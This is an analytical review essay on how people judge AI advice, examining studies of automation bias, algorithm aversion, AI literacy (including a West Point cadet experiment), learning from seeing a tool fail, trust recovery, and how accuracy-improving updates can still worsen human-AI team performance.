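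Switching is also an incomplete test of the hypothesis because it doesn't show whether the new answers were better. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn check this for people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When these people switched after the AI's advice, about half of the switches corrected a mistake among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot. This is the best evidence in the study that background helps people tell good advice from bad, but it again depends on the few people at the top of the scale. The measure is also flawed, because people whose first answers are worse have more mistakes to correct, so a larger share of their switches will be corrections even if they switch at random.

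### West Point cadets and a reliability label

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with people who had much more AI background. In May 2025 they gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students receive some instruction in AI. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

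The most relevant part of the experiment here is the label that came with each recommendation. Half of the time, it described the AI or analyst as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for this kind of identification. Otherwise, it described the adviser as still being tested and trained, which is much like a general warning.

Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. A matched sample of the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, respectively. The cadets, who knew more about AI, adjusted to the information about reliability, while the public hardly did.

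| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

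This result bears closely on the idea that warnings don't help inexperienced users. A warning that a system is "still being tested" is useful to someone who knows that AI can perform badly on cases it hasn't been trained for. Someone who doesn't know how AI systems are built may not see why testing matters, and so may learn nothing from the warning. If that is right, the same sentence about reliability would change an experienced reviewer's behavior but not an inexperienced one's, which is roughly what happened.

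The contrast between the groups is probably not due to chance. The label changed the cadets' rate by 3.9 percentage points and the public's by 0.3. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the difference between the two effects at about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing if the rounds were independent, but each person contributed up to ten, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

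However, reacting to the label could not make anyone more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it independently of whether the advice was correct. An adviser labelled well-tested was no more likely to be right than one labelled as still in testing. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. The label changed how readily they accepted advice, but the result doesn't show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

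Kahn and colleagues come closer to answering that question by calculating separate rates for wrong and right AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer against the features they could see. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. The difference is statistically clear, though the cadets' figure comes from only 20 rounds. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

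The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their percentages seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the person. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with advice, which is close to the 1,592 on which the percentages are based. For the cadets, the expected number is about 524 and the published number is 516.

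If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The advice would have been correct in about half of the 1,592 rounds, and people did not switch in 718 of those. That would be a rejection rate of around 90%, which makes little sense unless most of these people had already given the right answer. Cadets probably needed correcting less often than the public, so the two groups could have similar rates of not switching but respond quite differently to advice they needed.

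The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem. Kahn and colleagues also estimated that, in just the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for several differences between the groups. If cadets' first answers were right more often, wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled, so the comparison may understate their advantage.

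The paper also reports the overall switching rate inconsistently, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while the summary statistics give 14% and 23%. The paper does not explain the gap, but cadets switch less in both versions.

### Other explanations for the cadets' results

The two groups differed in more than AI background. The simplest alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched public. Guessing would give an average of 50%, since there were only two possible answers. The practice rounds had no time limit and gave feedback, so the public group either had not understood the task or was not paying much attention. People who are guessing have little basis for rejecting advice, and people who aren't paying attention may not read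 a label.

In the original survey, skill may have affected how people responded to the label. Among all of Horowitz and Kahn's participants, those with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time when the AI was labelled well tested and 16% when it was labelled still being tested. Those with low practice scores switched at about the same rate under both labels. Skilled and unskilled members of the public therefore differed in the same way as cadets and the public. The paper's figures break down the label's effect by practice accuracy and by trust in AI, but not by AI background. Splitting the existing data by background would test the hypothesis more directly than comparing cadets with civilians.

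The full survey also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the label did affect the general public. Across all nine countries and all ages, people were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was labeled as well tested. Their average background score was 0.23, slightly lower than the matched group's 0.25, although the two studies weighted the index differently, so the scores are not exactly comparable. If people need a fair amount of AI background before reliability information affects them, this larger group should not have reacted either.

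The effect may be missing in the matched group because the sample was too small. The full survey had about 80,000 rounds with advice, while the matched group had about 6,250, too few to reliably detect an effect of 1.7 points. The young, university-educated public may have used the label a little, as other people did. The cadets' reaction was still more than twice as large as the full public's, which needs explaining, but saying that experienced people use reliability information and inexperienced people don't would overstate the difference.

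The three-year gap between the surveys is a further problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that it hardly matters, because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. But they also write that some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI questions undoubtedly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. These two claims are hard to reconcile. By 2025, a student had probably used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes, so civilian students given a similar survey that year might have answered more like the cadets.

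The groups also differed in demographics, training and motivation. The cadets were American, while the matched public came from nine countries. Among the cadets, 72% were men and 59% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 43% and 36% of the matched public. Cadets expect to make such decisions in their careers, and the director of a course they were taking invited them to take part, with a small bonus in course points for finishing. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

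Kahn and colleagues tried to account for some of this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. It covered 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and included AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. Being a cadet predicted a much lower chance of following the wrong advice. AI background did not predict it. Its estimated effect was close to zero, with more background going with a slightly higher chance of following the wrong advice.

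This is the study's most direct test of AI background, and it doesn't support the idea that AI background protected the cadets. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the model included only a straight-line effect of background and would miss a curved one. The cadets as a group also had so much more background that some of its effect may have been counted as an effect of being a cadet. Practice accuracy did not predict following wrong advice either, so skill may not be the whole explanation, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Something about the cadets helped them, but the data can't show whether it was their AI instruction, military training, motivation or admission to a selective academy.

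The cadets are also an odd fit for the curve. Kahn and colleagues place them further along it, toward accurate judgment, but the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where reliance peaks in the equation from the 2022 survey. By the unadjusted averages, they are well past the peak. The changed weights make any exact placement unreliable, and a curve that could fit either result gives little guidance about who is at risk.

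### More discerning, or only more skeptical?

Other studies have used everyday tasks to compare how people with different levels of self-reported AI experience respond to right and wrong AI advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, based on data such as grades and tuition debts. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which data had influenced it, through highlighting, a bar chart or a written explanation.

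People with AI experience were less likely than people without it to switch to the AI's answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, the experienced group switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the inexperienced group. They also accepted fewer corrections when the AI was right and they had been wrong, at 47.1% compared with 51.0%.

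Putting these rates into the d' formula shows how much of the difference is discrimination.

| | Switched to wrong suggestion | Switched to right suggestion | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experience, all versions | 32.3% | 47.1% | 0.39 |
| No AI experience, all versions | 40.2% | 51.0% | 0.27 |
| AI experience, written explanation | 36.9% | 51.1% | 0.36 |
| No AI experience, written explanation | 73.3% | 76.7% | 0.11 |
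| AI experience, bar chart | 59.0% | 53.0% | −0.15 |

Overall, experienced people were less ready to accept suggestions and perhaps slightly better at telling good ones from bad, but both groups were poor at telling them apart. The groups differed most when suggestions came with written explanations. People without AI experience accepted about three-quarters of these suggestions, whether right or wrong, while experienced people were much less easily persuaded. Bar charts seem to have removed the experienced group's advantage. Experienced people who saw a bar chart switched to wrong suggestions more often than to right ones.

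All of these rates are descriptive, and some come from small groups. In the statistical model, AI experience had no significant effect on switching in general. It only reduced the persuasive effect of written explanations, and the model did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues carried out this analysis after setting aside their original research questions, when 87% of the participants who were shown an instruction hidden in one of the explanations missed it. They ask whether experienced people interpret explanations better or are just more skeptical, but could not tell from their data.

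*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a more promising pattern among chatbot users. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 answered each question first and was wrong on half of them. Participants could ask it more, search the web or consult another AI tool. To measure what the researchers call chatbot literacy, participants also rated their own understanding of seven terms related to AI and chatbots.

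When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher chatbot literacy were more likely to end up with the right answer, with each additional standard deviation of literacy multiplying the odds by about 1.5. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no significant difference. This pattern is consistent with more literate people being better at telling good advice from bad. Over all six questions, though, the benefit of literacy fell just short of statistical significance.

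However, people with higher AI literacy did not agree with the chatbot's wrong answers significantly less often. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. AI literacy may therefore have helped people find the right answer once they were suspicious more than it helped them become suspicious, perhaps because more literate users are better at searching. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this, but if it is true, AI background helps at a later step in the review than the hypothesis about warnings assumes.

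People who used chatbots more often had higher literacy scores, but they also trusted chatbots more. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of additional trust lowered the odds of a right answer by nearly a third. Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models because it overlapped with literacy and trust, so the study doesn't show whether frequent users did better or worse overall. People who start using a chatbot every day may learn more about how it fails but also become less inclined to doubt it.

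*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. AI help improved some radiologists' readings and harmed others', but their familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. This is stronger evidence than a survey in which people identified highly simplified threats in seconds, because the radiologists were qualified for the work and the readings resembled their job.

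Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points on average. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The study measured self-assessment, not the ability to spot a wrong answer. But reviewers decide when to stop checking partly by how well they think they are doing, so people whose knowledge of AI makes them confident may stop too soon.

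### What the questionnaires measure

These results may disagree partly because each study measured AI background differently, and some did so coarsely. Spillner and colleagues treated it as a yes-or-no characteristic, so someone who had tried a chatbot twice could be in the same group as a software engineer.

Few of the questions are about AI errors. One of the two quiz questions in the aircraft experiments was about the types of artificial intelligence, and the correct answer was "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". These are ways of training a system, and a person can know their names without knowing when an image classifier is likely to fail. Someone else may not know the names but may have learned from months of use that a chatbot invents references. That would clearly help her review the chatbot's answers, while knowing the names might not.

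Most of the other questions ask people to assess themselves, and a self-assessment reflects confidence as well as knowledge. The problem is worst for knowledge of AI's limitations, which matters most, because people can't judge how familiar they are with those limitations without some idea of how many they haven't come across. People in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve overestimate their understanding by definition, so any scale built from self-ratings would place them too high.

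Even people who answer honestly may misread a question. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to rate themselves on eight AI literacy items before choosing among AI advisers. One item stated that the person was never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. Fifteen people strongly agreed, and answers to this item were barely related to answers to the other seven. Park and colleagues note that this is common with negatively worded statements, which people easily read as their opposite, and they left the item out of the final score. The study can't show whether literacy helps people judge advice, because its advisers commented on personal dilemmas that had no correct answer.

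Asking people about their AI background after the task can also distort their answers. Yazan and colleagues asked about chatbot literacy after the six questions, and Kahn and colleagues asked about AI after the aircraft task. Someone who has just caught a chatbot in several mistakes may feel more knowledgeable than she did before the task. In that case, doing well would have raised her literacy score, rather than her literacy helping her do well.

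Random error in a questionnaire usually makes a real relationship look weaker, which may partly explain why AI background sometimes fails to predict good decisions, as among the cadets and the radiologists. But if a score mainly measures confidence, education or interest in technology, it may predict good decisions for reasons unrelated to knowledge of AI.

### Why giving people experience might not help

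These studies cannot show whether giving staff more experience with AI would improve their decisions, because in all of them people had acquired their AI background for their own reasons before the research began. This would be true even if a study measured AI background perfectly and found that people with more of it judged AI advice better.

Comparisons between people with more and less AI background are subject to self-selection. People who learn to program, follow AI news or try new tools differ from those who don't, and some of these differences could make them better reviewers regardless of what they know about AI. They may be more curious, better educated or more used to checking details on a screen. Someone who likes to look things up will probably learn more about chatbots and also catch more of their mistakes, but she might catch nearly as many if she had never read about AI.

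Checking seems to depend heavily on the person. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Which group a person fell into had more to do with her existing attitudes than with the particular answer. If habits like these come before AI experience, experienced users who check a lot may already have done so before they used AI.

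Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it often, and their trust makes them accept more wrong advice. Experience could make them more careful and still leave them no better at judging advice than wary people who rarely use AI. People who have had bad experiences with AI may also give it up, leaving those who found it reliable.

Researchers can adjust statistically for such differences only if they have measured them. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and practice accuracy. They did not measure how hard each person tried, which could well have differed between cadets taking part for course points and members of an online panel.

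The curve has the same limitation. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed each person once, so the low, middle and high parts of their curve represent different people. The survey doesn't show that anyone moves from wariness to over-reliance to good judgment as they learn. A retired teacher who has hardly heard of AI may be wary for reasons that a course would not change, and a programmer may have been careful with machine advice from the start. It would therefore be a mistake to cancel an introductory course for fear that it would cause over-reliance, or to expect a longer course to correct it.

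To measure the effect of experience with AI, researchers have to assign it at random, so that the groups with and without it differ only by chance in curiosity, diligence and everything else. They can randomly assign an hour on a tool that makes mistakes, or a short course, but not ten years of working with AI. Claims about what makes long-time users good reviewers will therefore probably continue to depend on comparisons between people who already differ in experience.

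## What people learn from using a tool and seeing it fail

Several teams have tested whether people who see a tool make mistakes during practice become less likely to follow it when it is wrong again. These experiments concern familiarity with the tool rather than background in AI.

A reviewer can learn from a warning that some of a tool's answers are wrong. By using the tool and later finding out which answers were right, she could also learn how often it fails, and on what. A paralegal who has looked up 200 of a chatbot's citations might learn that it rarely gets the name of a famous case wrong but often gets page numbers wrong. She can then spend her time checking page numbers. This makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones without making her warier of everything else the chatbot produces.

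### What has to happen before use teaches anything

The paralegal could learn this only because the chatbot made mistakes while she was using it, she noticed them, the law library confirmed that they were mistakes, and they had something in common that she could recognize in advance. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe dealing with an automation error as detecting, understanding and correcting it. Someone who corrects an error without understanding it learns little that would help them judge the next answer.

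Confirming suspected mistakes matters because reviewers also flag correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer flagged 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and used a tool that was wrong 2% of the time. Over 1,000 uses, she would flag about 9 real mistakes and 98 correct answers. If nobody told her which were which, more than 90% of the failures she thought she had seen would be correct answers, and any pattern she saw in them would mostly reflect her own misjudgments.

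At work, people often get more feedback on the advice they accept than on the advice they reject. A reviewer who accepts wrong advice may find out when a customer complains or a patient gets worse. If she rejects advice and does something else, she may never find out that the advice was right. A reviewer who is too suspicious therefore gets little evidence that she rejects too much.

The last condition, a recognizable pattern, is hard to meet with current AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what to expect, even though a calculator, unlike a person, is superb at arithmetic and incapable of anything else. AI systems can summarize huge amounts of text and still miscount the letters in a common word, an uneven mix of abilities that researchers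 call a "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan for the finding that people who have watched an AI system do one task often can't predict from that how it will do on another.

### How many uses it takes to meet an error

Even the first condition can take a long time to meet. If a tool has the same chance e of being wrong on every use, the chance of meeting at least one error in n uses is

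1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a tool has an error rate of 2%, someone who uses it 20 times has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of meeting at least one error. The table shows this chance for other error rates, along with the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. The last column is for a user who notices only half of the errors.

| Error rate | Chance of an error in 20 uses | Uses for a 95% chance of meeting one | Uses for a 95% chance of noticing one |
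|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 598 | 1,197 |

People who use a reliable tool without trouble become confident in it before they learn to be cautious. If 30 people in a department have each used a tool 20 times, and it is wrong 2% of the time, about 20 of them will never have seen it fail. They may feel that they know the tool, but 20 good answers in a row are weak evidence of its reliability. A tool that was wrong 14% of the time would still produce such a run about one time in twenty.

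A reviewer who sees one error learns that the tool can fail, which the notice already told her. To learn where it fails, she needs to see several errors. Suppose her work divides evenly into five types of question, and the first three errors she notices all concern the same type. If errors were spread evenly over the types, this would happen only 4% of the time, so she would have good reason to suspect a pattern. But with a 2% error rate, she needs 313 uses for a 95% chance of noticing at least three errors if she catches every one, and 628 if she catches only half. At five uses per working day, 628 uses take about six months.

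These figures assume that errors are independent and that the reviewer keeps checking at the same rate. Real errors often cluster, so someone whose work includes the difficult cases will learn faster, while a colleague with easier work may learn nothing. A reviewer who checks less after a long run of good answers will notice a smaller share of the errors and learn more slowly. Improving the tool also leaves fewer errors to learn from.

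### Practising with a tool that fails

Researchers can avoid this problem by making the tool fail early and often. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) did this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using an earlier version of the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used in 2012. The simulation's automated aid sounded an alarm when a part failed and then offered a diagnosis, so it could err by failing to sound an alarm or by giving the wrong diagnosis.

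The researchers told all 24 engineering students during training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults. These students had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter used their notes to tell them which ones they had missed. The other half trained with an aid that reported all ten faults. The experiment therefore compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the aid failing.

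In the main session, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The practised students had also looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The next time the aid missed a fault, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practised ones overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from their training.

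The last fault came with a correct alarm but a wrong diagnosis. By then, the aid had missed at least two faults for every student, yet 74% of students followed the diagnosis, and the groups barely differed. Practising with missed alarms had not made students check diagnoses more carefully either, as both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had already been more thorough when the aid was right. They checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

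With about a dozen students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But an earlier experiment tried the reverse, and its results fit the same pattern. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper gave people wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, these people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they did not watch the instruments more closely when no alarm was sounding. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey for a similar effect on checking. In that study, about five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis, too few to tell whether the training reduced the number.

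The benefit also failed to carry over when 45 people trained on a similar simulation for three and a half hours and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when it later misdiagnosed one. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in the lack of carry-over. One unreliable part did not lead people to reject the whole aid, and a well-informed user shouldn't reject it either. For safety, though, it means that people need to experience each kind of failure that matters. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing citations may still not check its arithmetic. This example extrapolates from a machine with two clearly separate functions to one that does everything through the same text box, where distrust may spread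 more easily. The evidence conflicts even for older machines. A 1996 study by Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another.

### Whether seeing a failure stops people from following the next one

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people who have seen wrong advice are less likely to follow it later, which practice with missed alarms couldn't show. This was the experiment in which 11 of 88 students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. The researchers had warned all 88 that the aid was not perfect. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Each student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end. The table gives the number who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

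| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Among people who had all received the same warning, a single experience of failure reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 20% to 5%. This supports the idea that experience has an effect beyond that of a warning, though the counts are small. The published p-value is below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives just under 0.05. The size of the benefit could also vary, because the share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments with this simulation. It was 43% in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment and 74% in the one with missed alarms.

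Students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis (97%, compared with 92% for the others) and did not take significantly longer. That difference seems small for such a large drop in errors. Some students in this experiment had opened every necessary reading without taking in what it said, so the early failure may also have made people read more attentively, though the researchers did not compare the groups' attention directly.

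The benefit doesn't seem to come from rejecting more advice overall. In the first experiment, students with the aid made almost no wrong repairs when its diagnosis was right, so they can't have rejected much correct advice. If this was also true in the second experiment, the drop from 20% to 5% corresponds to an increase of about 0.9 in d', a substantial improvement in telling right diagnoses from wrong ones.

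But these students were unusually well prepared to act on their suspicion. They had spent two practice sessions learning to diagnose every possible fault, and the readings clearly contradicted any wrong diagnosis. The simulation also gave quick feedback, because the warning light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair. In an office, a wrong answer from an AI tool may produce no signal.

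The benefit can be reconciled with a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Simple practice with a reliable aid gives people little reason to doubt the aid, so there is no reason to expect such practice to cure complacency. The early failure reduced how often students followed wrong advice but did not eliminate the problem, since two still followed the aid after seeing it fail.

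### Learning where a tool fails, or only to use it less

In the life-support simulation, students who distrusted the aid could check it. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, studied 577 American adults who could only decide how much they were willing to pay to use an AI system that drew diagrams from written instructions.

Each participant first watched ten attempts, seeing a sketch of the intended diagram, the instructions somebody had written, and whether the AI got it right. Before seeing each result, they could predict it and earn 10 cents if they were correct. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants had almost ideal conditions for learning, because the attempts ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy to make any pattern easy to spot, and a summary at the end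 gave the results.

They then looked at new sketches and bid for the chance to have the AI draw each one from their own instructions. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth. Someone who thinks the AI will succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents, if she is neither especially cautious nor fond of gambling.

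Participants bid less after seeing more errors. The last column below gives the sensible bid for someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

When the number of errors rose from one to five, the value of the chance fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. People who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten bid as if they expected it to succeed barely more than half the time. This looks like under-reliance on a good tool and a weak response to evidence about how good it is, but there are other possible explanations. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it well, and many people dislike even small gambles. Such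 doubts should affect the differences between the groups less than the level of the bids. The statistical evidence for those differences is reasonable, though the difference between three errors and five passes the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance.

Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, because easy errors are more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, and the difference was not significant. Easy errors did lower questionnaire ratings of how useful people expected AI to be, and that effect was significant on the same kind of one-sided test. People may therefore have thought less of AI without lowering their bids for this tool.

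These averages can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. A participant who saw the AI fail on the five simplest diagrams and learned the pattern would bid little for simple diagrams and a lot for complex ones. One who saw it fail on the five most complex and learned the pattern would do the opposite. The new sketches included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between, so the two participants' average bids could be the same. They could also be the same if both participants had learned only that the tool fails half the time. The paper does not report whether bids followed the pattern of errors, but the data are public, so someone could check.

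The clearest result about easy errors comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, including news, films and product descriptions, bid significantly less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones. After five easy errors, they also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI content more often. Both differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made.

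Perhaps people who hear little about AI expect it to find the same things easy that they do, so a failure on a three-box diagram makes it seem broken. People who follow AI news may already know that these systems fail in odd places. If so, people learn different lessons from the same errors depending on what they already believe. However, the question was about reading and watching, not about using or understanding AI, so this is at most a hint about AI background. It also doesn't show who learned the better lesson. Five failures on easy diagrams and five on hard ones are equally good evidence that a tool fails half the time, and someone who reacts more strongly to failures on easy diagrams may be overreacting.

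Neither the bids nor the life-support experiments show that people learn which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong from seeing it fail. The students learned that a particular function could fail and checked it more, while the bidders learned that the tool was better or worse overall. To test for this kind of learning, researchers would have to give people advice with errors concentrated in one kind of case, then record whether they accept less advice on those cases but as much as before on the rest. Anthis and colleagues propose a related experiment that would vary how easy the pattern of errors is to notice, for example by linking errors to unusual characters in a diagram's labels or by making them random.

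### After an early failure

Seeing a tool fail can make people too wary of it. The 2015 paper that named algorithm aversion found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it, and judged it more harshly than a human adviser for similar mistakes. Someone who abandons a tool after a bad first week may miss a lot of good advice. This wariness also tends to last, because a person who stops using the tool gets no new evidence about it, while a person who relies on it too much will continue to encounter its errors.

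Manzey and colleagues asked students at intervals to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after a wrong diagnosis at the start and was still low after five correct ones. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that failure, and even then trust remained below that of students who had seen no failure. A second wrong diagnosis, at the end, lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

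Students who first saw a failure only after 20 correct diagnoses also lost a lot of trust, which ended slightly below its starting level. The experiment therefore shows that failures affect trust more than successes do, but not that early failures affect it more than late ones. It ended at the late failure, so it can't show which kind of damage would have lasted longer.

Lower trust did not lead to obvious under-reliance either. As the students' trust in the aid recovered, they kept checking almost every necessary reading. This is close to the ideal outcome for a safeguard, because they again believed that the aid was usually right but did not accept it unchecked. They could do this because a check took a few clicks. The diagram bidders had no way to check an output before paying, so their doubts could only lower their bids. An early failure may therefore do more good when checking is quick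 and more harm when the only alternative to trusting a tool is not using it. None of these experiments tested this by giving the same people the same failures with and without a way to check.

### After a long good run

Using a reliable aid poses the opposite risk. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which good advice leads the operator to trust the aid more and check it less. Because the aid is reliable, this usually has no bad consequences, which encourages her to check even less. A failure breaks the loop, but the more reliable the aid is, the longer it may take to fail.

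According to Bahner and colleagues, several older studies found that complacency arises particularly when a system's reliability is high and constant. The 2010 review adds that it appears when people have to divide their attention between the automated task and other work, and that experts are also susceptible. Familiarity with a tool therefore offers little protection. After two years of smooth use, a reviewer may know the program well but be less ready for a wrong answer than she was in her first week.

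The life-support experiments provide mixed evidence of a growing danger. During Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not necessary for verifying a diagnosis, but they kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. Dropping the optional checks may have been sensible, since it saved effort and the remaining checks were enough to expose a wrong diagnosis. However, students skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more work. They completed 98% of these steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened.

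In the second experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the final wrong one. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. These numbers are too small to suggest that long use helps, and they don't show that it hurts. But the longer run lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues caution that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years. The uninformed students in Vicente and Matute's first tissue experiment did follow more wrong advice as their much shorter session went on, though they still guessed the AI's error rate well. Using a reliable tool may weaken people's habit of checking it more than their belief that it makes errors.

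People may need to keep practising the task without help. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates a human operator with a network of simple connected units, reproduces earlier experimental findings that complacency depends on how much the automation's reliability varies, and that handing control back to the operator from time to time counteracts it. With AI advice, a radiologist might similarly read every tenth scan before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would keep up her habit of looking and give her an independent judgment to compare with the AI's. But the simulation reproduces findings about monitoring machines, so it is not evidence that the method works for AI advice. The method also would not help a reviewer who can't do the task alone.

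### When an update makes experience wrong

What a reviewer learns about where a tool fails depends on the tool staying the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the team of person and AI perform worse, because the new version may fail on cases where the person has learned to trust it.

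In an invented example, an AI tool reads the totals on 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, all on handwritten invoices. The clerk reviewing them has learned this pattern, so she checks every handwritten invoice and accepts the printed ones unchecked. She catches 90% of the errors on the invoices she checks, so 10 get through. The vendor then releases a new version that makes only 60 errors, 20 on handwritten invoices and 40 on printed invoices in foreign currencies. The clerk still checks only the handwritten invoices, so she catches 18 of those errors and none of the printed ones. Now 42 errors get through, more than four times as many as before, even though the tool's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%.

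The harm comes from the 40 new errors, on invoices that the old version read correctly. If all 60 of the updated tool's errors had been on handwritten invoices, only 6 would have got through. If it had made 80 errors, all on handwritten invoices, only 8 would have got through. A less accurate update can be better for the team than a more accurate one, as long as its errors fall where the team already expects them.

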